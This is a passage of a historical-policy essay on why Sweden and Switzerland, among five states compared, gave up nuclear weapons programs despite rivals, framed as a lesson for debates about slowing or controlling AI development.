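# States that gave up nuclear weapons programs despite rivals, and what their example suggests for AI

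## What a nuclear weapons program needs and what giving one up means

Far more countries have been able to build nuclear weapons than have built them. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 that developed the capacity between 1939 and 2012, only 10 of which acquired an arsenal. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted about 31 whose governments had explored the idea, 17 of which launched a weapons program. Sweden, Switzerland, South Africa, Brazil and Argentina all took steps toward nuclear weapons and then abandoned the effort. South Africa had six finished weapons when it stopped. Brazil and Argentina later founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), the world's only two-country nuclear inspection agency.

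A state that renounces nuclear weapons runs the risk that its rival will not, and a single bomb can destroy a city and could decide a war. Yet Calame (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons*, a review of the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas's work, points out that many countries with the necessary expertise chose other kinds of defense, often on the advice of their own soldiers, while poorer states such as Pakistan and North Korea pressed on and succeeded. Pelopidas uses the term "capability determinism" for the belief that any country able to build the bomb will build it.

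People who debate AI ask the question because a standard argument against slowing AI down is that a rival would carry on regardless. An essay in Time describes the worry that if a careful laboratory pauses, a reckless one will shape the future. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, replied that not building the most dangerous systems deserves at least some consideration. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the AI developer Anthropic went further in June 2026 and urged its competitors to help build a multilateral regime of AI arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) rejects the comparison with weapons. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that states compete over its inputs, such as talent and compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI systems), so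 arms control has nothing suitable to count and cap.

### Two routes to fissile material

The main constraint on building nuclear weapons is a lack of fissile material, the material that explodes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). Fissile material here means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium.

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element with slightly different masses. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope a weapon needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. It is difficult and expensive because the two isotopes are so alike chemically that a plant has to separate them by mass. Operators usually turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, and each round raises the share of uranium-235 a little, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries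 Create Nuclear Weapons?* explains. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent or more, and weapons-grade uranium is usually 90 percent or more.

A fuel plant is closer to a weapons plant than those percentages suggest. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 percent, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms. Going from 4 percent to 90 means removing only about 167 more. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, so the true ratio is less lopsided, but most of the work still goes into making ordinary reactor fuel.

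Plutonium, the other route, hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. In a step called reprocessing, a plant then dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. The separation itself is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but used fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. *Nuclear Weapons*, a course chapter from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, notes that some reactors run on natural uranium. A state without an enrichment plant can therefore still take the plutonium route.

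All of this equipment has civilian uses. Power companies buy enriched uranium, and some countries reprocess used fuel to burn the plutonium in reactors. Operators can also reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to make weapons material, so it is hard to tell what a government intends from the equipment alone. In the 1970s West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with both an experimental enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, and some analysts suspected that Brazil wanted a bomb. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) reviewed the history of each state that explored or pursued nuclear weapons. They found no evidence that Brazil wanted a bomb and concluded that it wanted technological independence.

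Countries still have commercial reasons to want enrichment plants. Russia holds more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and a US law will ban imports of its enriched uranium from 2028. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that several countries are therefore considering building their own plants to protect against a supply shock. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that civilian programs add to a state's technical capacity to build weapons, but argues that people overstate how often states with these programs go on to seek weapons.

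### Delivery and testing

A state that has fissile material must still build a working device and have an aircraft or missile that can carry it to a target. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) lists a country as possessing nuclear weapons only once it has a device it can deliver. Under that rule a test explosion is neither sufficient nor necessary, because a country might test a device too unwieldy to carry or field a weapon it has never tested.

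Testing still matters politically, and governments have sometimes blurred what a test means. India described its 1974 explosion as peaceful. Ten years later, the Brazilian air force proposed its own "peaceful" explosion, which President Figueiredo rejected.

Building a nuclear force that could deter a well-armed adversary takes longer still. France first tested a bomb in 1960, but Calame judges that its arsenal became a credible deterrent in 1979 at the earliest. A middle-sized state therefore had to weigh decades of spending on a nuclear force against spending the same money on aircraft, tanks and air defenses.

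### Where a state can stop

The earliest stage is study, when leaders ask whether their country could and should build a bomb. Scientists may do work that would help build one, but there is no dedicated program yet.

Nuclear latency means having the skills and plants to build a weapon fairly quickly without having built one. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, estimates that a state with enrichment or reprocessing technology may be just a few months from a bomb. A state can have this capability whether or not its leaders have decided to build one. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, observes that Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all have it now, and that few if any foreign observers think they are working on weapons. Governments can also use latency in diplomacy. In 1973, before Spain joined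 NATO, its government showed US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger a study indicating that Spain could build a bomb quickly. Fuhrmann reads this as a request for more American protection.

Pursuit is harder to define. Our World in Data applies the word to any active program to acquire nuclear weapons or to gain the ability to build them at short notice. Fuhrmann reserves the term "dedicated weapons program" for cases where the leadership has decided to develop the bomb, the work is a national priority with broad domestic support, and nobody intends to reverse course. A state that develops the ability to build weapons but puts off the decision to do so would count as pursuing them under the looser definition and as merely latent under the stricter one. This difference explains much of the disagreement over how close particular countries came to the bomb.

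The last stage is finished weapons. Of the five countries only South Africa reached it.

| State | Rival it feared | Furthest stage reached | Renunciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Soviet Union | Latency: able by 1968 to produce weapons within a few years | August 1968, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Switzerland | Soviet Union | Study: official plans, no production | 1969, end of the program |
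| South Africa | Angola, with Soviet backing | Finished weapons: six | July 1991, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its weapons destroyed |
| Brazil | Disputed: Argentina, or nobody | Latency: secret enrichment program from 1979 | November 1990, joint declaration with Argentina |
| Argentina | Disputed: Brazil, or nobody | Latency: secret enrichment plant, revealed in 1983 | November 1990, joint declaration with Brazil |

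The estimate for Sweden comes from Jonter's *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (2010), and the date of its signature comes from Physics Today's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*. The political scientist Vipin Narang groups the five states similarly, but by strategy rather than stage. MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not* summarizes his categories. Sweden and Switzerland are "hard hedgers", which kept the option open without a close American alliance. Brazil and Argentina are "technical hedgers", which had pieces of the technology but never turned them into weapons. South Africa is a "hider", and the only one Narang knows of that finished its bomb in secret without a great power's protection.

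The column of rivals is based largely on Monteiro and Debs, who count a country as an adversary only if the would-be nuclear state saw it as a direct and independent threat that could justify getting the bomb. They therefore list Angola as South Africa's adversary but leave out the Soviet Union and Cuba, reasoning that both threatened South Africa only through the Angolan movement they supported. They find no adversary for Brazil or Argentina, though many accounts portray the two as arming against each other. They argue that the two countries' last direct conflict was in 1828 and that they worked together to get around American restrictions on nuclear supplies. If Monteiro and Debs are right, two of the five cases are weak evidence about restraint by states that face an enemy.

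The date a state gave up nuclear weapons also depends on what one counts as giving them up. Brazil and Argentina promised in November 1990 to renounce nuclear tests and draft a mutual inspection agreement, but they did not sign a treaty giving up nuclear weapons outright until July 1991. South Africa ended its program in 1989 but did not disclose until 1993 that it had built weapons.

### Treaties, inspectors and protectors

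The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, which had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, may keep them for the time being, though Article VI obliges every member to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. All other members promise not to receive, manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons, and to open their peaceful nuclear activities to inspection, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection*. Enrichment and reprocessing remain legal, so a state can be latent and still comply fully with the treaty. Brazil and Argentina long refused to join because they thought the two classes were discriminatory, but Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

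The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American governments concluded in 1967, bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. Unlike the NPT, it gives no state in the region special rights. Brazil and Argentina nonetheless opposed it during the negotiations, and it took full effect for them only in 1994.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards, which combine accounting, inspection and surveillance, to check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. In 2016 it applied them to about 1,300 facilities in 179 countries, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Ordinary safeguards deal mainly with what a state has declared. Most NPT members have also signed an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared activities. Even so, the Union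 of Concerned Scientists cautions that outsiders have only a limited ability to verify the stocks a country reports.

A nuclear umbrella is a nuclear power's promise, or presumed readiness, to defend another state with its nuclear weapons. A protected country has less need of its own bomb, which offers a simple explanation of restraint, but this explanation fits some of the five states better than others. Sweden was officially neutral, yet Monteiro and Debs count the United States as its informal protector because both governments prepared for American help in a war with the Soviet Union. They find no such preparations for Switzerland. They also list the United States as an informal protector of South Africa, mainly because it took South Africa's side in the Angolan war of 1975–76, but that is weak evidence that it would have used nuclear weapons to defend South Africa.

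Norway, a NATO member, declined to host American nuclear weapons, partly because it questioned whether the United States would risk a nuclear war to defend it and partly because the weapons would have made it a target. Calame adds that the vast majority of countries have no nuclear umbrella and do not seek one.

### Declining to build, stopping and dismantling

The phrase "gave up the bomb", often used of all five countries, covers quite different acts. Sweden prepared for more than twenty years but never decided to build a weapon. In 1984 and 1990, Brazilian governments rejected military proposals to make an explosive device. A government in that position gives up an option it had kept open rather than existing weapons, and outsiders may struggle to tell a firm refusal from a postponement.

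Stopping a nuclear weapons program means shutting down existing work, as President Collor de Mello did in 1990 with Brazil's secret enrichment program. Staff lose their jobs or move to civilian work, ministries lose budgets, and someone has to decide what to do with the plants. "Nuclear reversal" is the usual term for a state's decision to stop a weapons program or dismantle weapons it has. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* distinguishes it from nuclear restraint and from hedging, in which a state keeps the option to build weapons.

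Dismantling finished weapons is by far the rarest of these acts. SIPRI lists four states that have had nuclear weapons and got rid of them: South Africa, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The last three inherited theirs when the Soviet Union broke up, and Our World in Data does not count them as nuclear powers because they never had operational control. South Africa is therefore the only country to have destroyed an arsenal it built itself. A disarming state has to take the weapons apart, dispose of the fissile material, dismantle the infrastructure and find new work for the people who ran it. It must then convince everyone else that it has hidden nothing. SIPRI considers this probably the hardest technical problem in disarmament, and still unsolved.

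A state that takes any of these acts still knows how to start again, and Levite warns that some states may yet abandon restraint. A state can also keep its plants when it gives up a weapons program. By the time Brazil joined the NPT, it had mastered the whole range of technologies for producing nuclear energy. Monteiro and Debs write that this had been the purpose of its program from the beginning.

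## Sweden: twenty years of preparation and no bomb

Eleven days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Sweden's Supreme Commander asked the National Defense Research Institute, known by its Swedish initials FOA, to report what was known about the new weapon. FOA was then four months old. By the following summer, 27 of its researchers and 27 outsiders were working on nuclear weapons.

The fullest account of what they did is the historian Thomas Jonter's *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001), which draws on FOA's archive, much of it newly declassified. Sweden's nuclear inspectorate commissioned the study to show the IAEA that all such work had ended. The Additional Protocol that Sweden had signed required it to declare only its current and planned nuclear activities, and the inspectorate added the history voluntarily.

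### A weapons option inside a civilian program

In December 1945 FOA's head of chemistry, Gustaf Ljunggren, proposed that Sweden build reactors for energy and get plutonium as a by-product. This reversed the American approach, in which civilian nuclear energy had been a by-product of building bombs. The plan saved money and scarce scientists, but it also tied the bomb to the power engineers' timetable and budget.

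FOA's first full study, in 1948, was optimistic. Sweden had good scientists and a lot of uranium, though of low grade. The researchers preferred plutonium because enrichment looked too complex and expensive, and they thought a weapon would take about eight years, probably longer. In 1947, the government had set up AB Atomenergi, a company it controlled, to develop civilian nuclear energy. Under a 1949 agreement, FOA took charge of weapons research, while AB Atomenergi was to build the reactors and a reprocessing plant. Their work was never fully separate. When FOA wanted a new study of bomb production in 1953, it gave the job to Sigvard Eklund, by then AB Atomenergi's head of research.

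The engineers settled on reactors that use heavy water, which is water made with a heavier form of hydrogen. These reactors can run on natural uranium, so Sweden could fuel them from its own shale and avoid American export controls. AB Atomenergi built two large ones. Ågesta, south of Stockholm, started up in 1963 and ran until 1974 for civilian purposes only. Marviken, near Norrköping, never went into operation.

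By 1955 FOA had concluded that Sweden could build a weapon if it had the plutonium. Jonter therefore dates Sweden's nuclear latency from that year, two years earlier than the standard estimate.

The public learned of this in 1954, when the Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund, openly called for nuclear weapons. He wanted them mainly for use against an invading force, but also as a deterrent. FOA planned for 100 small, tactical weapons for the battlefield. The planners first considered delivering them by attack aircraft, and later also by missiles and submarine torpedoes. Saab had sketched a bomber that could have carried heavier weapons to Soviet territory, but that project ended in 1957.

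A group advising the Supreme Commander produced the most thorough plan in February 1962. The group estimated that 100 weapons would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, depending on the reactor and on what would carry the weapons. That was about 5 percent of the defense budget over ten years, or 2.7 percent over fifteen. The group wanted Sweden to prepare step by step, arm itself if no international ban emerged, and destroy the plants if one did. Delays to the civilian reactors had meanwhile pushed the expected date of the first weapon from 1966 to 1972.

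### Was Sweden six months from a bomb?

In 1985 the journalist Christer Larsson reported in the magazine *Ny Teknik* that by 1965 Sweden had needed only six more months to produce its first weapon. He also alleged that a small circle of ministers, officers and scientists had deceived parliament. The government appointed an inquiry under Olof Forssberg, a defense ministry lawyer, who rejected nearly all of these claims in 1987. Jonter accepts some of Larsson's criticisms but not the six-month estimate.

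Sweden still had no reprocessing plant when it signed the NPT in 1968. AB Atomenergi had bought land for a plant on the west coast but never built it. In 1961 military planners had estimated construction would take four years. FOA's laboratories used only about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium in total, far too little for a weapon.

Heavy water was also scarce. Ågesta used some from the United States, and diverting it to weapons would have broken a 1956 cooperation agreement. Norway could not guarantee enough, and plans for a Swedish plant at Ljungaverk failed. According to Physics Today, Sweden planned for two Saab fighters, the Lansen and the Draken, to carry the bombs, but the aircraft still needed technical work.

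Jonter judged that Sweden could probably have made its first weapon within two years of deciding to build one. That looks a little short. The figure comes from a classification by the political scientist Stephen Meyer, whose most advanced category assumes that a state already has a reprocessing plant, or at least a shielded laboratory that can do the same job. In 1965 the Swedish military estimated five and a half years from decision to production, but that was for a program of 100 weapons with a specially built reactor. A single crude device might have come sooner. Jonter's later phrase, "within a few years", is probably as precise as the evidence allows.

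Looser descriptions are common. The publisher of Jonter's 2016 book describes Sweden as "very close to putting a bomb together" in the 1960s. A summary of Cole (1996), in *Atomic Bombast*, states that everything was in place by the late 1950s, several years before Ågesta started up. Jonter himself denies that Sweden had a nuclear weapons program in the strict sense, since nobody decided to build a weapon.

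### How Erlander put off the decision

Tage Erlander, the Social Democrat who was prime minister from 1946 to 1969, at first favored a Swedish bomb. He had studied some physics at university and kept up with the research through an old friend who was a physics professor.

Swedlund's appeal forced the parties to take sides. By 1955 the Conservatives supported the bomb, the Liberals were leaning that way, the Social Democrats were split and the Centre Party had no position. The cabinet first discussed the question in November 1955, ten years after FOA had started work.

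In February 1956 Erlander asked the Social Democratic party board to wait. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about the technology, and that a Swedish decision to build might disturb the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both sides could see an advantage in waiting, since opponents would have time to campaign and supporters would have time to prepare. Inga Thorsson nevertheless announced that the party's women's federation, which she led, would publicly oppose the bomb. Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, left the meeting in protest. The board put off the decision until 1958.

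By then Erlander could no longer claim ignorance of the technology. FOA drew up two research programs for the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, to choose between. The "device program" would lead to a prototype weapon in 1966. The "protection program" would study how to defend the country against other states' nuclear weapons. The programs were closer in size than their names suggest. FOA wanted 395 people and about 120 million kronor for the device program, and 283 people and 100 million for the protection program. In July 1958 the Riksdag chose the protection program and left open whether Sweden would build a bomb.

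Protecting soldiers from a nuclear weapon requires knowing what the weapon can do and, to some extent, how it works. In 1960 the government tried to separate protection research from weapons development by forbidding FOA to do research meant to provide a technical and economic basis for making weapons. That spring and summer, AB Atomenergi delivered the detailed studies FOA had ordered of a plutonium factory, including its costs and staffing.

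Forssberg's inquiry found that FOA had always stayed within its limits. Jonter thinks FOA exceeded them a few times, but mentions the possible defense that it was gathering the information for the Supreme Commander, whom the ban did not bind. In 1962 the government stopped issuing the ban. Jonter suspects that ministers wanted the work to continue and did not dare ask an increasingly hostile parliament for permission. But he does not accept that parliament was misled, partly because the Riksdag's defense committee was entitled to see the secret papers.

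Foreign inspectors would have had great trouble telling whether FOA's research in those years was meant to protect Sweden against nuclear weapons or to build them. Much of the work would have been useful for either purpose, and Swedish officials themselves could not agree on where protection research ended and weapons research began.

Erlander had begun to have doubts by 1957. In 1961 he told the foreign minister, Östen Undén, that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable, but he did not campaign against them. In 1965 the military wanted to start design work and to stockpile heavy water and uranium, so that Sweden could build weapons quickly if it decided to. FOA asked for 6 million kronor, but the government granted 3 million in its 1966 budget and restricted the money to other defense research. Jonter regards this as the point when Sweden gave up its plans in practice.

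The outcome was already settled when the Riksdag accepted in 1968 that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest. The government signed the NPT that August and ratified it in January 1970. FOA had closed its plutonium laboratory by 1972. It later sent its remaining uranium to a research center and poured its last few kilograms of heavy water down the drain.

### The campaign and the quarrel over money

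Public opinion turned against nuclear weapons while Erlander waited. In 1957, 40 percent of Swedes wanted them, 36 percent did not and 24 percent were unsure. By 1965, only 17 percent were in favor, 69 percent were against and 14 percent were unsure.

Thorsson organized grassroots meetings. Unions, churches and temperance societies joined in. In 1958, 21 well-known writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that grew into a national campaign group, the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons. The group refused to let communists speak for it, so that nobody could dismiss it as a Soviet front. Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the issue between 1954 and 1959.

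Undén meanwhile worked at the United Nations, where in January 1957 Sweden proposed a moratorium on nuclear tests. From 1962 the Social Democrat Alva Myrdal led Sweden's work on a new disarmament committee in Geneva. This diplomacy influenced opinion at home and made a Swedish bomb more awkward each year.

How much the campaign changed policy is unclear. Polls show that opinion turned against the bomb before the government ruled it out, which fits the view that voters pushed the government to do so. But Erlander had kept quiet and left the debate to the bomb's opponents, so he was partly responsible for the change in opinion.

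The armed forces lost their enthusiasm for more practical reasons. The army and navy expected most of the nuclear money to go to the air force. The air force was developing an expensive new aircraft and feared that the bomb would take money from it. American strategists had also begun to move away from answering any attack with massive nuclear strikes, and Swedish officers reconsidered their own plans. In 1965 the Supreme Commander called the bomb a political matter and asked only for research money.

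The 1962 planners had claimed that Sweden could afford the weapons without significant cuts elsewhere. If they were right, Sweden was not simply too poor for a bomb. But a few percent of the total budget could still be a large part of the money available for new equipment, and none of the armed services wanted it taken from their own share.

### American fuel, missiles and an undelivered promise

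Sweden had chosen heavy water and its own uranium to avoid depending on other countries. In the late 1950s the United States cut the price of enriched uranium, which made Sweden's approach comparatively expensive. Enriched uranium fuels light-water reactors, which use ordinary water. Weapons-grade material is harder to get from their spent fuel than from that of heavy-water reactors. Buyers also had to promise not to use American uranium for weapons.

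AB Atomenergi's customers wanted cheap electricity, and the American fuel was far cheaper than uranium from Swedish shale. By the early 1960s the plan was to use it even in Marviken, a heavy-water reactor. That would have given the United States the right to inspect the reactor, and Sweden could not then have used it to make plutonium for bombs. Defense officials considered switching to Swedish uranium later but concluded that the change would be slow, costly and hard to conceal. From 1965 the civilian program went ahead without regard to military needs.

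Swedish scientists wondered whether this was the purpose of the low price. In January 1963 Jan Rydberg, an FOA chemist, asked Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg denied any political motive, then asked whether Sweden was planning to build nuclear weapons. Rydberg answered that there was no such program, but that the protection research would be useful if Sweden ever decided to have one. Seaborg replied that the United States would take a very negative view of that. In 2001 Jonter left open whether the price cut was a deliberate strategy, but in his 2019 Physics Today article he stated that the United States meant it to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

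Missiles gave the United States a second source of leverage over Sweden. Sweden wanted modern weapons to face the Soviet Union, and the United States eventually allowed it to buy American missile systems and manufacture them itself. The terms appear in the National Security Council's 1960 *Statement of U.S. Policy Toward Scandinavia (Denmark, Norway and Sweden)*, which directed American officials to be ready to sell Sweden modern weapons systems, but to provide no nuclear warheads and to discourage Sweden from making its own.

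The council had military reasons for discouraging a Swedish bomb, as well as worries about proliferation. It considered Sweden's forces by far the most effective in Scandinavia, and it expected that a bomb program without outside help would be long and costly and would take money from those forces. It held this position even though it noted that a Swedish bomb might encourage Denmark and Norway to accept American warheads, which Washington would have welcomed.

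Under the same National Security Council paper, the United States was to be prepared to help Sweden, acting through NATO or the UN, if the Soviet bloc attacked only Sweden. People cite this passage as proof of an American nuclear umbrella, but it does not mention nuclear weapons, and being prepared to help is not a commitment to do so. There is also no evidence that anyone in Washington told the Swedish government about it.

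Bergenäs, a nonproliferation researcher, reports that some analysts believe Sweden and the United States made a deal that put Sweden under the American nuclear umbrella. Jonter makes a more modest claim in Physics Today, that Swedish commanders seem to have noticed a change in American attitudes and concluded for themselves that the umbrella now covered them. That belief made it easier for them, and for the Conservatives, to give up on the bomb.

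### How much each cause explains

Sweden had in practice given up its plans for nuclear weapons two years before it signed the NPT, so the treaty confirmed the decision and made it harder to reverse. The broader movement behind the treaty may have mattered more, and Jonter includes stronger international norms among the causes of Sweden's decision. Sweden had helped to create those norms, including through a 1961 initiative at the United Nations to find out on what terms states without nuclear weapons would agree to renounce them.

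The supposed nuclear umbrella cannot explain why Erlander first put off the decision, because he did so four years before the American paper. It may explain why the officers gave in so quietly in 1965, but that explanation rests on an inference about what they believed.

Cole puts more weight on strategy. The Soviet Union had warned that there was no such thing as a neutral nuclear deterrent, and Swedish leaders reasoned that a bomb would make their country a more likely target in a war between the blocs. Erlander's 1961 remark to Undén fits this explanation well. But the strategic argument didn't persuade everyone. The 1962 planning group considered the risks of owning nuclear weapons and still recommended them.

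Cole also argues that Sweden could not pay for a welfare state, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons all at once. The planners' figures suggest that it could have paid for all three with some sacrifice. Cost probably mattered mainly because the services quarrelled over it, so the military no longer presented a united front.

American fuel seems to have mattered more. Its effect was perhaps more political than financial, since the cheapest option in the 1962 plan, which also assumed the cheapest means of delivery, already used a reactor built only to make plutonium. As long as the power reactors could also make weapons material, Sweden could move toward a bomb without anyone having to vote for one. Once those reactors depended on American uranium, the government would have had to ask the Riksdag for an openly military reactor at a time when more than two-thirds of the public opposed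 the weapons.

Jonter writes in Physics Today that it is hard to imagine Sweden reversing course without Prime Minister Erlander's skillful management. This is plausible, but Erlander did not plan the reversal from the start. In 1956 he was trying to keep his party together and did not yet oppose the bomb. Delaying the decision gave the other factors time to take effect. If the Riksdag had voted in 1957, when the public was evenly divided and the officers were united in favor of the bomb, the result might well have been different.

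Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons program without waiting for a Soviet concession, and it received none. But it had strong conventional forces, and many of its officers believed that the United States would help.

### Sweden's nuclear debate in 2025 and 2026

Sweden gave up its neutrality and came formally under the American nuclear umbrella when it joined NATO in 2024. Within a year, many Swedes doubted that they could rely on American protection. In the spring of 2025, the country's leading liberal newspaper, *Dagens Nyheter*, asked whether French nuclear weapons should protect the whole continent or whether Sweden needed its own deterrent, perhaps shared with its Nordic neighbors. Ebba Busch, then deputy prime minister, favored French or British protection. The defense analyst David Carlqvist proposed a Nordic "nuclear union" with a common arsenal.

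A few people want a Swedish bomb. In *Why Sweden needs the bomb*, Wennstrom, a research fellow at the Swedish Defence University, argues that nationalist parties could come to power in France, Britain or Germany and withdraw their protection, and that even the Nordic countries might quarrel over a shared arsenal. Wennstrom points out that Sweden could legally leave the NPT if its supreme interests were in danger. According to Bergenäs, Sweden joined West Germany and Italy during the treaty negotiations in insisting on a right to withdraw at three months' notice, because it doubted that the nuclear powers would disarm.

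Wennstrom concedes that the main obstacle is Sweden's lack of an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The lack of a reprocessing plant also held it back in 1968. Wennstrom hopes that France and Britain would share their technology, but this would require two nuclear powers to help another state leave a treaty they support. New power stations alone would not give Sweden either kind of plant. The four parties that agreed on a new center-right coalition in late November 2026 will maintain the previous government's strong focus on nuclear energy, according to *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (Cunnane, 2026).

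The government has chosen to supplement NATO's protection with France's. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence", which lets European partners take part in France's nuclear planning and exercises but leaves any decision to fire with the French president. According to *Nuclear past and present of Scandinavia* (2026), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, Sweden was among the first eight countries to join. French and Swedish officials held the first meeting of a joint nuclear steering group in Paris on 23 April. Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson said that Sweden would take part in NATO's planning but would not have nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime.

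Cooperation has continued since then. When Macron visited Kristersson on 31 August, the two governments agreed to deepen their defense ties (Regeringskansliet, *Sverige och Frankrike fördjupar försvarssamarbetet*, 2026). In October Sweden sent Gripen fighters to Steadfast Noon, NATO's annual nuclear exercise (Regeringskansliet, *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon*, 2026). Busch is now foreign minister. The defense minister, Pål Jonson, is due in Paris on 8 December for talks with his French counterpart (Regeringskansliet, *Försvarssamarbetet med Frankrike i fokus när försvarsminister Pål Jonson besöker Paris*, 2026).

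## Switzerland: official plans that never reached production

Switzerland, also neutral, began work on a bomb in the same year as Sweden. On 5 November 1945 Karl Kobelt, the minister responsible for the army, called a conference in Bern that founded the Study Commission for Atomic Energy. Paul Scherrer, a physicist at the federal technical university in Zurich, led the commission. In February 1946 Kobelt secretly instructed it to try to develop a Swiss bomb, according to the Swiss National Museum's *The Swiss atomic bomb* (2019).

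When the government asked parliament to fund nuclear research that year, Kobelt spoke of the work's military importance but said that Switzerland did not plan to arm itself with nuclear weapons. The official history, *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (Stussi-Lauterburg, 1996), calls this a rather liberal interpretation of the secret instructions. An honest statement would have brought foreign pressure that Switzerland could not have resisted. It remains unclear how much Scherrer personally did toward a weapon.

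Uranium was hard to find. A May 1946 letter, listed by the Swiss diplomatic archive Dodis, reported no chance of buying 10 tonnes in the United States. In the mid-1950s Switzerland bought about 10 tonnes from Belgium and had it refined in England. Roughly half went to Diorit, a heavy-water research reactor that started up in 1960, and the rest to a gunpowder factory at Wimmis. Officials stamped the files secret, although a member of parliament had described the reserve in a popular magazine in 1958.

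The reserve was too small for an arsenal. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain about 70 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA's rule of thumb is 25 kilograms per bomb. Even if an enrichment plant had wasted nothing, 50 bombs would have required nearly 180 tonnes.

### The statement of July 1958

By 1955 the work had slowed. The Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 revived it, and in March 1957 the chief of the general staff, Louis de Montmollin, convened a new secret commission to study how Switzerland might acquire nuclear weapons. The commission favored preparing to acquire them.

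That November the country's senior officers discussed what the weapons would be for. Etienne Primault, who commanded the air force, imagined an aircraft like the French Mirage carrying atomic bombs to Moscow. De Montmollin argued that the army might have to use them on Swiss soil, even if this caused great harm to civilians. Officers also feared that without the bomb Switzerland would be the Soviet Union's "number one target", according to The Independent. Swedish leaders, by contrast, came to believe that having a bomb would attract an attack.

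On 11 July 1958 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, publicly declared that the army needed the most effective weapons to protect the country's independence and neutrality, and that these included nuclear weapons. Many people took this as a decision to build or buy them. In August the government explained that it had only decided in principle to keep studying the question (Bolliger 2010, *Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot*).

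In October 1958 the foreign ministry's chief lawyer, Rudolf Bindschedler, gave the Swedish ambassador a more precise condition. Switzerland would acquire nuclear weapons only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could no longer keep their monopoly on them. France broke that monopoly in February 1960. The new chief of the general staff, Jakob Annasohn, promptly asked for permission to seek commercial offers for nuclear weapons from the United States, Britain and even the Soviet Union, and to propose cooperation on tests to France and Sweden. Although Bindschedler's condition had been met, the Federal Council refused and ruled that nobody could make such inquiries without a further decision from the council.

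### Two votes that left the option open

Swiss citizens can propose a constitutional amendment by collecting signatures. It passes if it wins a majority of both voters and cantons, the country's states. Opponents of the bomb used this procedure in 1959 to propose a ban on making, importing, storing or using nuclear weapons in Switzerland. The Social Democrats, who were divided over the ban, instead proposed requiring a popular vote on any decision to acquire the weapons.

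| Date | Proposal | Yes | Turnout | Cantons for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 1962 | Ban nuclear weapons | 34.8% | 55.6% | 4 to 18 |
| 26 May 1963 | Require a popular vote before acquiring them | 37.8% | 48.8% | 4½ to 17½ |

Supporters of the ban said that defending Switzerland with nuclear weapons would be collective suicide and that the birthplace of the Red Cross should not seek such weapons. Opponents replied that a ban was premature because small and "clean" bombs would soon be possible. The vote split sharply along language lines. The ban won 70.7 percent of the vote in Neuchâtel and more than 60 percent in Vaud and Geneva, but every German-speaking canton rejected it. In parts of central Switzerland, fewer than one voter in five supported it.

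The milder proposal did hardly any better than the ban. It won a higher percentage of the vote, but turnout was lower and it received fewer yes votes. Bolliger (2010), in *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament*, describes a heated campaign in which the Social Democrats fought rather listlessly for their own initiative. Their opponents asked voters to trust politicians, who could act quickly and see secret information.

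Neither vote was on whether Switzerland should build a bomb, and a voter could oppose a permanent ban without wanting a bomb. But the results left the government free to continue, so the electorate did not stop the Swiss program. In its *Bericht des Bundesrates an die Bundesversammlung über das Volksbegehren für das Entscheidungsrecht* (1962), the Swiss Federal Council took the first result as agreement that the option of nuclear weapons should stay open. It opposed a compulsory referendum partly because it thought scientists and companies were unlikely to begin expensive development if the public might reject it at the end.

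### Plans for bombs, tests and a uranium plant

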